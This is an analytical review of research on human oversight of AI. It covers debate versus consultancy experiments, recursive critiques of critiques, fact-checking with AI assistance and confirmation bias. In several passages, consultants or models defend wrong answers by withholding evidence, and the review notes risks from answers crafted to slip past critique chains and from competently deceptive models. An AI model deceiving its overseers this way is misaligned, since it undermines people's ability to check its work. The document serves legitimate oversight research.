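With only 16 judges, the study could easily have missed an effect of a few points. It also has one turn fewer than a dispute between a producer and a critic. Each counter-argument attacks an opening argument, but nobody then defends that argument, so the second round resembles a critique as much as a rebuttal.

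### When the judge cannot read the story

The results changed when judges could not read the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges saw only what the debaters wrote and the passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. The debaters therefore had evidence that the judges could not see.

Nineteen people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Two debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns replying. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotation. After every round, the judge wrote comments or questions, stated how likely each answer was, and either ended the debate or accepted a small penalty to continue.

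Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The researchers did not assign people to the two formats at random. They added consultancy partway through, and the pool of participants changed over the months. The difference was still just significant after they controlled for who was judging. Consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistaken rulings in consultancy, the judge failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence.

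To illustrate the difference, the researchers printed a debate and a consultancy on the same question. The question was why Pashkov, a Soviet spy in a story called "The Cool War", sells weapons to two Cuban agents. The right answer is that he wants scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wants the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. After the opening statements, the judge gave the right answer only a 30% chance and complained that the debater defending it had quoted nothing about weapons. The debater replied that its quotation mentioned "a cache of small arms". The judge admitted the mistake and moved to 60%. In the third round, the debater quoted a sentence in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he took from the Cubans in a stolen car to incriminate them, and the judge moved to 99%.

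In the consultancy, a single consultant defended the wrong answer. The consultant included the scene in which Pashkov pockets the invoice but never the one in which he plants it. The judge asked what someone on the other side would quote. The consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest, but said it would be hard to build a case on that. After 11 turns, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, suspecting that the consultant was hiding something.

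This was a hand-picked example, and the benefit did not extend to the AI debaters of the time. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human debaters, and often repeated passages the judge had already seen. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, so judges caught dishonest AI consultants more often than dishonest human ones.

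*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found an advantage for debate with AI debaters. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, and a model that could not see the story picked the most persuasive one. Debates lasted three rounds. The researchers instructed each debater to make its case in the first round, criticise its opponent in the second and answer the opponent's criticism in the third. Each side therefore answered its critic as a producer would, although both sides acted as producer and critic.

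The researchers chose 21 human judges from 30 recruits, based on how well they explained their rulings and how often they agreed with one another. These judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. Judges who saw only the question and the two possible answers were right 60% of the time.

The 28-point improvement over unaided judges is weak evidence about the effect of replies, because someone who knows nothing about a story will do better after reading almost any honest quotation from it. The 10-point advantage over consultancy is more informative, but neither study tested human judges on debates without replies, so some or all of that advantage could come from presenting a second position rather than from the replies.

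### Rounds, questions and effort

The debates between people were shorter than the consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 and about two-thirds as many words. The debaters also needed to reveal less of the story, quoting 3.5% of it on average, compared with 5.8% for consultants. A judge can rely on an unquoted claim more safely when an opponent has had the chance to contradict it, whereas a judge hearing only a consultant has to keep asking for proof.

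In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, a quarter of the mistaken rulings in human debates came after a single round, when the judge had seen only the opening statements and neither debater had replied to the other. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and immediately ended the debate, so neither debater could respond to the judge's new reasoning. The researchers suggested making judges wait one more round in both situations.

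That would be an easy precaution, but the evidence for it is thin. At 84% accuracy, judges made only about 25 mistakes in 154 debates, so a quarter of the mistakes is about six debates. Judges may also have made many correct rulings after one round. Without knowing how many, we can't tell from the mistakes whether stopping early made judges less accurate.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* tested AI judges on debates of up to six rounds and found that they were most accurate after one or two. GPT-3.5 became considerably less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4 Turbo stayed about level. The debaters answered criticism in the third round, so the rebuttals did not make these judges more accurate. The researchers thought the debater defending the wrong answer became more persuasive as the debate went on, partly because the honest debater chose its quotations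 badly.

Human judges always saw three rounds in that study. Of the 16 who answered a survey, three-quarters found debates easier to judge than consultancies. None said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and 44% thought more than three would be useful. But judges may feel that extra rounds help without becoming more accurate, so the survey doesn't show whether people would also have done as well with fewer rounds.

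The two studies suggest different answers to whether judges should be able to ask questions. In pilot debates for the 2023 study, judges could not take part and were sometimes left with basic confusions. Honest debaters also tended to stop too soon because they overestimated how strong their case looked to someone who had not read the story. But in the 2024 study, human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions.

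Adding judges improved accuracy more than adding questions did. When the researchers pooled several people's rulings on a question and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had read a different debate on the question, so some of the gain may come from averaging out weak debates rather than careless judging. Each additional ruling also takes another person's time.

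Experts could save time by asking for a rebuttal only when they are unsure. When the researchers excluded rulings made with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and 94% of the rulings on them were correct. This approach would work only for experts who know when they are unsure. The judges in the 2023 study were less reliable at this. When they were at least 95% confident in their rulings while judging human debates, they were right 88% of the time.

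### Hidden evidence and the expert who can see everything

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* gives three possible reasons why debate helped its judges but not the judges in the 2022 studies. Its debates had no fixed end, so a debater who lied always risked a reply. Its judges could ask questions. They also couldn't read the story, so they had to rely on the debaters.

The 2024 study makes the first two explanations less likely. Debate beat consultancy in that study even though every debate ended after three rounds and judges who could ask questions did no better than those who couldn't. Of the three explanations, only the information gap fits both successful studies, although other things changed too, including the baseline. The 2022 studies compared arguments with no arguments, while the later ones compared debate with a consultant who was wrong half the time, which is an easier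 baseline to beat than the story itself.

Other results from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* suggest that much of the benefit came from the evidence. AI judges were more accurate when they saw only the debaters' quotations than when they saw quotations and arguments together, and they did worst with arguments alone. Of the human judges surveyed, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. In two-thirds of the debates that people judged wrongly, the debater with the right answer had used the evidence poorly, usually by choosing weak quotations.

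The researchers also tried debate on questions without a hidden text. GPT-4 judging a debate between copies of itself did worse than GPT-4 answering by simpler methods on nine of ten sets of general knowledge and reasoning questions. *Empirical Progress on Debate* mentions that Google DeepMind also found no benefit on questions without a hidden text, in tests with weaker AI judges.

If replies help only by revealing hidden evidence, they have little to offer an expert who already has the whole proof or program. The accuracy figures are consistent with this. People with unlimited time to read the story answer about 89% of hard QuALITY questions correctly, and probably more of the unusually clear ones in the 2024 study. With debate, judges who could not read the story reached 88%, roughly what they would have achieved by reading it. None of these studies shows that debate would improve a careful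 reader's accuracy.

But experts with access to all the material have seldom read all of it. The judges in the 2022 studies had more text than they could read in the time, and the snippets helped them because clicking on one took them straight to the passage. The arguments around the snippets added no measurable benefit. The most useful part of a rebuttal may therefore be the reference to a line, file or definition, and the argument around it may be unnecessary. Researchers could test this by giving some experts the producer's full reply and others only the places it cites.

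If a proof skips a step, there is an information gap even though the expert has the whole answer. When a reply fills in the step, the expert can check it, much as the judges could trust a verified quotation. A producer's unsupported statement about what is normal in its field is closer to the arguments without quotations that served AI judges worst.

The Pashkov debate shows another way a reply can help. The judge first changed their mind because the debater pointed to words the judge had already seen and missed, not because of hidden evidence. Judges overlooked a clear argument or key evidence in 38% of the mistaken debate rulings in the 2023 study, and misread the debate or overlooked key evidence in 25% of those in the 2024 study. Experts working through a long answer will overlook things too.

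However, the debater could correct the misreading only because the judge had stated it. A producer who writes one reply to a critic knows what the critic got wrong, but not what the expert has misunderstood. To get the same benefit, the expert would have to state their doubt before asking for the rebuttal. The 2024 study found no average gain from letting judges ask questions, but its judges could not look anything up themselves, and nobody has run the comparison with experts who can.

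These judges also differed from experts in starting without an opinion. In 91% of the sessions in the 2023 study, they started between 45% and 55% confident in either answer. An expert usually starts with a view of which techniques work and which claims are plausible, and a reply may have to overcome that view. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* studied a problem closer to this one, in people with strong beliefs about COVID-19.

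## Critiques of critiques by human annotators

Each debater in those experiments had an answer to defend. An expert facing a disputed answer could instead read a third party's assessment of the critique. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, had people and AI models write such assessments, and then assessments of those assessments. In one experiment, people answered hard exam questions after reading AI critiques, and also after reading AI critiques of those critiques. Comparing the results gives some idea of what an expert would gain from the extra reading.

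### Why judging a critique might be easier

Training on human feedback relies on the fact that checking an answer is usually easier than producing one. Wen and colleagues hypothesize that judging a critique is likewise easier than writing one, since a critique is also something a person has to produce. They also hypothesize that each further level of critique is easier to judge than the one below. If both hypotheses are true, people who cannot assess an AI's answer directly could still supervise it from a few levels up, much as managers review their staff's assessments without going through every detail.

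Wen and colleagues give the example of a complex mathematical proof. Reviewing it from scratch is hard, but a critique has already picked out the key steps, so a reader can go straight to them. This is convincing when the critique alleges an error, such as a failure at step 4, because the reader can check that step, which should save a lot of work. But if the critic writes that the proof is correct, the reader can only be sure by reading the proof, so judging the critique should save very little.

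### What each level contains

First, someone answers a multiple-choice question and explains the choice. The writer of a critique compares two such answers. The writer of a critique of critiques reads the question, both answers and two critiques of them, and the writer of a third-order critique reads all of this plus two critiques of critiques. Everyone finishes by giving reasons and choosing an answer to the original question. Wen and colleagues express the critique-of-critiques step as C²(Q, R₁, R₂, C₁, C₂) → (T², A²), where Q is the question, R₁ and R₂ are the answers, C₁ and C₂ are the critiques, T² is the new reasoning and A² is the new answer.

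No one in this scheme is assigned to defend their own work. A higher-level critic can side with one critic, both or neither, which Wen and colleagues see as the main difference from debate. The "self-critiquing" in the title refers to the AI version, in which one model writes the answers and all the critiques. Even there, the model compares two texts and does not defend an answer against criticism. The results are therefore evidence about third-party assessments and provide little evidence about a producer's own replies.

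One sample question asks which of four options does not reflect the value of handing down traditional crafts. One annotator chose the use of farm tools such as ploughs and hoes. Another chose the making of medical pottery, because the text mentions kitchen pottery but not medical pottery. Two critics sided with the second annotator. A third person assessed the critiques and agreed with them, adding that one critic's argument about the farm tools was weak, though this did not affect the answer.

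That last comment was a ruling on a critique, and it did not change the ruling on the answer. Wen and colleagues scored only the answers, so their accuracy figures show how often people got the question right after reading other people's attempts. The first hypothesis is about how often people judge a critique correctly, which these figures do not measure. Someone assessing two critiques has seen four earlier attempts, and this would probably help even if judging a critique were as hard as writing one.

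### People judging people

The 32 annotators had bachelor's degrees, 22 of them in science or engineering, and most had worked full-time labelling data. They answered 64 questions on each of five tasks without looking anything up. The tasks were English reading from CET-6, a test for Chinese university students that few had passed; mathematics from the gaokao, China's university entrance exam; Chinese reading from the gaokao; verbal, logical and numerical questions from the civil service exam; and visual puzzles from the civil service exam. Wen and colleagues assigned annotators at random to write answers, critiques and critiques of critiques, so all three came from the same pool of people.

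Accuracy rose at every level on every task. In school mathematics it went from 66.3% for answers to 82.5% for critiques and 90.6% for critiques of critiques. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 3.2 to 3.9 and then 4.0.

However, a critique of critiques takes more labour than the level below it. It requires five pieces of work: two answers, two critiques and the final assessment. Wen and colleagues treat each piece as taking about the same effort. For the same total effort, one could instead collect three critiques of the same two answers and take a majority vote, and they report how well this performs.

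| Task | Answers | Critiques | Critiques of critiques | Majority vote of critiques, equal effort | Gain over the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 0.2 points |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% | 4.0 points |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.6% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 0 |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% | 2.6 points |
| Civil service questions | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% | 1.0 points |

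Without the adjustment for effort, critiques of critiques beat single critiques by 4.6 points on average. Against the vote, the average gain is 1.6 points, or one question in 64. With 320 questions, a gain that small could easily be chance. Asking a third person for another ordinary critique would give about two-thirds of the apparent benefit of judging critiques. On the visual puzzles, a vote among five people who had only answered the question reached 78.1%, about one question behind.

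Wen and colleagues also compared each level with "naive voting", which takes the most common answer from all the earlier stages and breaks ties at random. Critiques of critiques beat this by between 3.1 and 9.4 points, so the annotators were doing more than counting earlier answers. But the naive vote is easy to beat because it gives the original answers as much weight as the more accurate critiques. It also adds no fifth piece of work, so the majority vote is a better guide to how to use an annotator's next 15 minutes.

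For English reading and school mathematics, annotators also critiqued the critiques of critiques. These third-order critiques were right 67.2% of the time in English reading and 93.8% in mathematics. A vote among three critiques of critiques, which takes the same effort, scored 63.0% and 91.1%. The gains of 4.2 and 2.6 points are somewhat larger than most of those at the level below and are the study's best support for the second hypothesis, but they amount to fewer than three questions in English reading and fewer than two in mathematics.

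### What the minutes leave out

Annotators took less time on four tasks with critiques of critiques than with critiques. The average time fell most on Chinese reading, from 13.9 to 10.3 minutes. It fell by 2.9 minutes on civil service questions and by about one minute each on English reading and the visual puzzles. It rose by 0.9 minutes in mathematics, where accuracy improved most. Annotators had more to read at the higher level, so even an unchanged time would be mildly encouraging.

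These times cover only the last person in the chain. Including the two answers and two critiques that this person relied on, the total is between 74 and 87 minutes per question, depending on the task. The totals support the assumption behind the equal-effort comparison. On school mathematics, the chain took 73.9 minutes, and two answers with three critiques would have taken 73.0.

The unrecorded human time matters less if AI models write the answers and critiques, because then only the last person spends any time. An expert adjudicator would be that person, so the recorded minutes would be the right measure, but they are imprecise here. Wen and colleagues limited annotators to 20 minutes per question and enforced the limit through deadlines for whole packages of questions. In the later experiment with AI-written material, several averages exceed 20 minutes.

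The order of the work may also have affected time and accuracy. People can only criticise answers that already exist, so for any given question the higher levels came later. By then the annotators may have had more practice, and Wen and colleagues held feedback sessions during the work to improve the procedure and guidelines. Some annotators may also have seen the same question at two levels. Random assignment across levels doesn't prevent this, though Parrish and colleagues ruled it out in their first reading experiment.

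### Three proposed explanations

Wen and colleagues suggest three reasons why higher levels might be easier. One, which they cite from research on assessment, is that people are better at comparing two things than at judging one by itself. This could explain why critiques, which compare two answers, were 11.4 points more accurate on average than the answers. It doesn't explain why critiques of critiques would be easier than critiques, because both are comparisons.

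They also propose that higher-level critics can stop looking at specific details and apply more general standards of judgment. The traditional-crafts question suggests otherwise. Its answer depended on whether a text mentions kitchen pottery or medical pottery, and the people at each level settled it by going back to that detail. Wen and colleagues' own guidelines also told critics to focus on the key errors that affect the answer. A critic who finds the decisive detail saves the next reader from searching for it, but that reader still has to look at it.

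The third explanation is that each critique gives the next person a structure to build on, so they do not have to start again. This fits the time saved on Chinese reading, where earlier critics had presumably found the relevant passages. It also fits the result from Parrish and colleagues, whose judges worked faster once they had excerpts from the story. But building on earlier analyses should give better results than a vote among separate opinions, and on Chinese reading the vote did just as well. The gap was noticeable only in mathematics. This may be because a mathematical mistake is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, so one person who reads a correct critique can overrule two who missed the problem. Nobody has tested this, and a gap of four percentage points on 64 questions amounts to fewer than three questions.

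### People judging AI

For the second experiment, Wen and colleagues chose tasks on which AI models did better than the annotators. These were the last two, and hardest, multiple-choice questions of gaokao mathematics papers, and reading questions from TEM4, a test for university students of English. On their own, the annotators got 43.8% of the mathematics questions and 34.4% of the English ones right. Two models that are weak by today's standards, the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, wrote the answers and critiques.

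Annotators then worked at each level, using AI-written texts instead of the earlier human work. An annotator writing a critique saw two AI answers. One writing a critique of critiques also saw two AI critiques, and one writing a third-order critique saw two AI critiques of critiques as well. The second annotator resembles an adjudicator who sees an answer with its critique, and the third resembles an adjudicator who also sees a third party's assessment of the critique.

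| Task and model | Accuracy with AI answers | With AI critiques added | With AI critiques of critiques added | Change at the last step | Minutes at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% | 1 question fewer | 23.9 to 16.6 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% | 3 questions fewer | 21.3 to 22.9 |
| English, 7B | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 2 questions fewer | 18.1 to 16.5 |
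| English, 72B | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% | 5 questions more | 15.5 to 16.9 |

Adding AI critiques of critiques lowered people's accuracy in three of the four settings and raised it in one. Across all four, correct rulings fell from 165 to 164 out of 256. Adding the AI critiques themselves had raised the total from 159 to 165, with accuracy improving in three settings and declining in one. The extra level hardly changed people's confidence, and it made them faster in two settings and slower in the other two. The only large time saving was in mathematics with the smaller model, where annotators spent seven minutes less and got one fewer question right.

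Wen and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion because they compare people's accuracy with that of the AI texts those people had just read. People did better in ten of twelve cases, and from this Wen and colleagues conclude that recursive critique lets people oversee AI even when the AI is better at answering. People certainly did far better with the AI's material than without it. But a harder standard is to compare people with an AI model that is given the same texts and asked for the next critique. Wen and colleagues have figures for this comparison at the first two steps. In mathematics, people beat the model by 5 to 7 points. In English, they beat it in two cases and lost in two.

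The benefit people added also shrank at the last step. After reading AI critiques, people were on average 5.3 points more accurate than the critiques themselves, but after reading AI critiques of critiques, they were only 2.2 points more accurate than those. The gap narrowed because the AI texts were slightly more accurate and the people slightly less. This is consistent with annotators deferring more to the AI as the number of texts grew, but it could also come from a handful of questions being answered differently.

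The choice of questions also favours the method. Wen and colleagues removed any question that the model always got right or always got wrong, since these would produce no disagreement. In practice, an expert doesn't know which questions the model always gets wrong. On those questions, the answers and critiques would probably all repeat the same mistake, and an expert who followed them would accept it.

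### How much 64 questions can show

If people's true accuracy is 65%, a score on 64 questions has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35/64), or about 6 points. So a score of 65% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 53% to 77%. None of the four changes at the last step is large compared with this uncertainty.

People answered the same questions with and without the extra level, so one can also count how many rulings changed. The biggest difference was five more correct rulings, in English with the larger model. The evidence for an effect is strongest if exactly five rulings changed and all of them improved. Even then, if the extra level had no effect, all five would change in the same direction one time in 16. If some other rulings got worse, which is likely, the evidence is weaker still.

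The average effect across the four settings is almost exactly zero, but the study could have missed a real gain or loss of several points. The results therefore don't show that critiques of critiques harm people's judgment, though they also give no reason to expect a benefit. Suppose the extra text changed whether the ruling was correct on one question in five. A study would then need about 630 questions, roughly ten times as many as in each setting here, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. At 20 minutes a ruling, the two conditions together would take more than 400 hours of annotators' time.

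The human-on-human results have the same weakness, though they are more consistent. Critiques of critiques were more accurate than the equal-effort vote on four of the five tasks and tied on the other. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would still win all four untied tasks one time in eight. Wen and colleagues call the evidence encouraging in their abstract, which is fair. In their list of contributions, they say that they "validate" the first hypothesis, which is too strong a claim for an average advantage of one question in 64.

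### Models judging models

The AI critiques of critiques may have been too poor to help anyone. Wen and colleagues tested a range of models on mathematics, science, general knowledge and reading questions, and found that critiques at any level had difficulty outperforming the models' first answers.

The researchers looked more closely at two models, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, on questions that each model got right at least once but less than 70% of the time. Some of the critiques' apparent advantage over the first answers comes from this selection, because a model that was unlucky on a question tends to do better on another try. Comparisons between the higher levels are less affected. Across the two models and five sets of questions, giving the model critiques lowered its accuracy in seven of ten cases, by an average of 1.2 points over all ten. Then giving it critiques of critiques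 raised accuracy in nine of ten cases, by an average of 1.0 points. The critiques of critiques mostly recovered the accuracy lost to the first critiques, and a model could have done about as well by comparing the two answers without any critiques.

Another test sorted the cases by whether the two texts given to the model were right. When only one was right, Qwen2.5 14B chose the right answer 55.5% of the time as a critic, 55.7% as a critic of critiques, and 52.3% at the third level. Gemma 2 9B improved from 42.3% to 51.1% over the three levels. In these disputed cases, neither model did much better than choosing between the two texts at random. When both texts were wrong, Qwen2.5 14B found the right answer less than 2% of the time at every level.

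An expert who reads such a model's critique of a critique has more to read but learns little about which side is right. The expert may also feel more confident because several texts agree. Wen and colleagues list false confidence in oversight among the risks of their method, along with answers designed to pass through the whole chain of critiques unnoticed.

Models have become better critics since then, partly through training. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write critiques and reported gains of 9.02% on familiar tasks and 5.70% on unfamiliar ones for Qwen2.5-7B, the smaller of the two models whose critiques Wen and colleagues' annotators had read. Size seems to help too. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that larger models were better at criticising their own work.

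It may also matter that one model wrote everything the annotators read. In tests reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, most models did worse when they reviewed their own solutions, while all of them improved when they reviewed one another's. OpenAI's o1-mini was the exception, gaining an average of 3.3% from reviewing itself, but it gained 15.6% when models reviewed each other. Most models levelled off or declined after the first round of feedback. A model assessing its own critique may repeat the misreading that produced it, so an expert who wants a third party's view would do better to get it from a different model.

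## Fact-checkers shown opposing AI assessments

Wen and colleagues' annotators always read an AI's conclusion together with its reasons, so it is unclear from the results which of the two helped or misled them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated the two by showing people different portions of an AI fact-checker's work. In one condition, people saw two complete assessments with opposite verdicts. Participants could also search the web themselves, so they did not depend on what the AI quoted.

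### Sending people the uncertain cases

In each task, a person had to decide whether one sentence from a response by Google's Gemini was accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from late 2023 and early 2024, and three specially trained raters had already labelled each one. Gemini was the producer, the AI fact-checker was the critic (though it could also approve a sentence), and the person was the adjudicator.

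The fact-checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims and searched the web for evidence for and against them. It then selected word-for-word quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times per sentence and used the most common verdict. The fact-checker's confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences and individual people about 75.1%. A majority vote among several people reached 80.6%. But people did better on the sentences the AI was least sure about. Where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. The researchers sent these 280 sentences to people and let the AI decide the other 1,638, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. (They chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly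 flattering.)

This is much like calling in an expert only when a producer and a critic disagree. On each of the 280 sentences, at least 38% of the AI's runs contradicted its verdict. The AI's help is also riskier when people are sent only such cases, because its verdict was wrong on nearly 40% of them, compared with about 12% of all sentences.

### What each kind of help did

Jain and colleagues then compared ten groups of raters, recruited online for general competence rather than skill in fact-checking. One group had no help. The other nine each saw one of the following:

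- search results only
- search results and the quotations selected as evidence
- the verdict, with or without the confidence score (two groups)
- the evidence and reasoning, with or without the verdict and with or without the confidence score (four groups)
- two complete assessments, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate

The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences. Figures marked "about" are estimates based on the study's overall accuracies and regression results.

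| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Verdict, evidence and reasoning | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing assessments | 64.9% | about 69% | about 59% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |

Jain and colleagues define raters as over-relying on the AI when they do worse than unassisted raters on sentences the AI got wrong. This is a sensible measure because people make many of the same mistakes without help. Raters who saw the verdict with its evidence and reasoning over-relied heavily. Compared with unassisted raters, they made about 25 more correct rulings where the AI was right and about 18 fewer where it was wrong. Adding the confidence score, which was low on all these sentences, did not prevent this. Even a verdict with only a confidence score caused some over-reliance.

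Search results and evidence were the only help that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). They helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. But with nine comparisons, a result at least this strong would turn up by chance nearly one time in five. The evidence group wasn't significantly more accurate than the group that also saw the verdict and reasoning, but it was clearly more accurate than the group that saw two opposing assessments (p = 0.003).

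The best kind of help also depends on how often the AI is right. If the accuracies in the table stayed the same, raters would do better with the verdict and reasoning once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some other kinds of help beat evidence on sentences where the AI was more confident. The AI's accuracy is more likely to be below that 74% threshold when an expert sees only disputed answers.

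### Two assessments that never meet

Jain and colleagues call the condition with two opposing assessments "AI Debate", but neither assessment was written in response to the other. They took the highest-scoring run for each verdict and displayed the two together. Neither assessment was written to defend an assigned answer, and neither came from the model that had written the disputed sentence. The condition therefore tests the effect of opposing assessments rather than the effect of a rebuttal.

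Showing raters both sides removed their over-reliance on the AI, but also the benefit of its help. Their accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of unassisted raters, whether the AI's main verdict was right or wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the assessments, which contained twice as much text as the next longest form of help. They also note that nobody had trained the model to argue both sides. Better-written assessments might have helped raters more.

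An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. The workers saw the claim alone or with Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation, both, or two ChatGPT explanations that argued for opposite verdicts. The table shows their accuracy, split by whether ChatGPT's single explanation reached the right verdict, which it did for 78% of claims.

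| What workers saw | Single explanation right | Single explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two opposing explanations | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |

Fact-checkers shown opposing explanations were much more accurate than those shown a single explanation when that single explanation was wrong, but much less accurate when it was right. Weighting the two cases by how often each occurred gives them an overall accuracy of about 69%, compared with a reported 73% for fact-checkers shown passages and 74% for those shown a single explanation.

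One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third all-time in wins by a baseball manager. ChatGPT repeated this in its supporting explanation and ranked him fifth in its refuting one, citing Wikipedia both times. Workers in this condition saw no passages, so they could only judge which explanation sounded better. The sentence from Wikipedia would have settled the matter, but a reply from either side might have added only another assertion.

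An opposing view also helps only if it offers a better alternative. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found that explaining why one option was better than another did not reduce over-reliance. When the AI's recommendation in that experiment was wrong, the alternative it discussed was even worse, so people chose the better of two bad options. An expert could face the same problem when a producer's answer is wrong and the critic proposes a worse correction.

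### Slower raters, and raters who improved

Every form of help that Jain and colleagues tested made raters slower. Search results alone added the most time, and evidence also added a lot, perhaps because raters visited the linked pages. Raters who saw opposing assessments took longer too, so if they ignored the material, they apparently spent some time on it first.

Si and colleagues found that explanations saved a lot of time, but only when they replaced reading the passages. Workers took 1.0 minute per claim with an explanation, 2.5 minutes with passages, and 2.7 minutes with both. An expert who intends to check the disputed answer anyway is in the same position as the workers given both, because the explanation adds to the reading.

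Evidence also stopped improving accuracy in a later round, when Jain and colleagues reopened the task to people who had done it before. Unassisted raters now got 74.1% of the 280 sentences right, slightly more than newer raters had with evidence. Showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

This makes the study's best overall result harder to interpret. When the researchers collected enough evidence-assisted ratings to take majority votes on the uncertain sentences, the combined system reached 91.3%, but earlier participants could also take part in that experiment. In the later round, the combined system reached 90.3% with unassisted raters and 90.5% with evidence. Much of the improvement over the original 89.3% may therefore have come from practice.

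Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their rulings right. The bonus didn't reduce over-reliance on the verdict and reasoning. Among raters offered the bonus, those who saw evidence scored 72.4% and those without help scored 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Experts probably have more in common with the practised raters than with the newcomers. That is a reason to doubt that even well-chosen evidence would raise experts' accuracy by six points, as it did for the first group of raters, and to worry about giving them an AI's conclusions on the cases where the AI is least reliable.

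### Arguments for both answers, followed by questions

Raters might make better use of opposing arguments if they could question the model afterwards. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban. GPT-3.5 had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Everyone could question the model freely, but half first read its arguments for both answers.

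People who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't and 75% for the model alone. The arguments had no significant effect on overall accuracy, but they did help on the questions the model had got wrong. If they had no effect on the other questions, the four-point overall difference would mean a gain of about 16 points on these. However, the researchers had not planned to analyze these questions separately, and each person saw only one of them.

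The arguments seem to have made people more sceptical of the model. On average, the odds people gave to its original answer rose about threefold if they had read both arguments and fivefold if they hadn't. The model was usually right, so the more sceptical people who read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall, though they chose the right answer about as often as those who hadn't.

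Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the model had originally been wrong. In 20, the model had switched to the right answer. In 40, people had drawn out contradictions, pieced together useful information, or both. Si and colleagues' workers also caught many wrong explanations by spotting contradictions in them. So a producer's rebuttal could help an expert by accidentally exposing a bad answer. But this depends on the producer defending the answer inconsistently, and Recchia and colleagues warn that it would fail with a model that was consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

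### Research that confirms the AI's answer

In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions from similar fields over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers gave a first impression, read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time"; its accuracy was 75%. Half also received six AI-written questions to guide their research.

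The guidance did not help. Freelancers who received it were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. Specialists who reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

More surprisingly, people became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One freelancer followed all the suggested lines of research on a medical question and concluded that the AI must be right because nothing specifically disputed its answer. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

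Another ten people answered the questions through web research, without seeing any AI answer, and were right 73% of the time. Two of them outscored all 106 freelancers in the main experiment, while two others did worse than nearly everyone. Ten people are too few to show that people should do their own research before reading the AI's answer, but the result makes the order worth testing. An expert could look for errors before reading the critique, and judge the critique before reading the rebuttal.

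### Doing well by knowing when to defer

The version of the study published in 2026, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues), gives more prominence to a reanalysis of an influential 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult questions while chatting with an AI model. These people did better than the model alone or people working alone, and reported strategies such as cross-examining the model.

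The transcripts suggest a simpler explanation for the set of questions that tested factual knowledge. People averaged 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. They did best when they sent no messages. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, but not on questions about long stories, where people had little relevant knowledge of their own.

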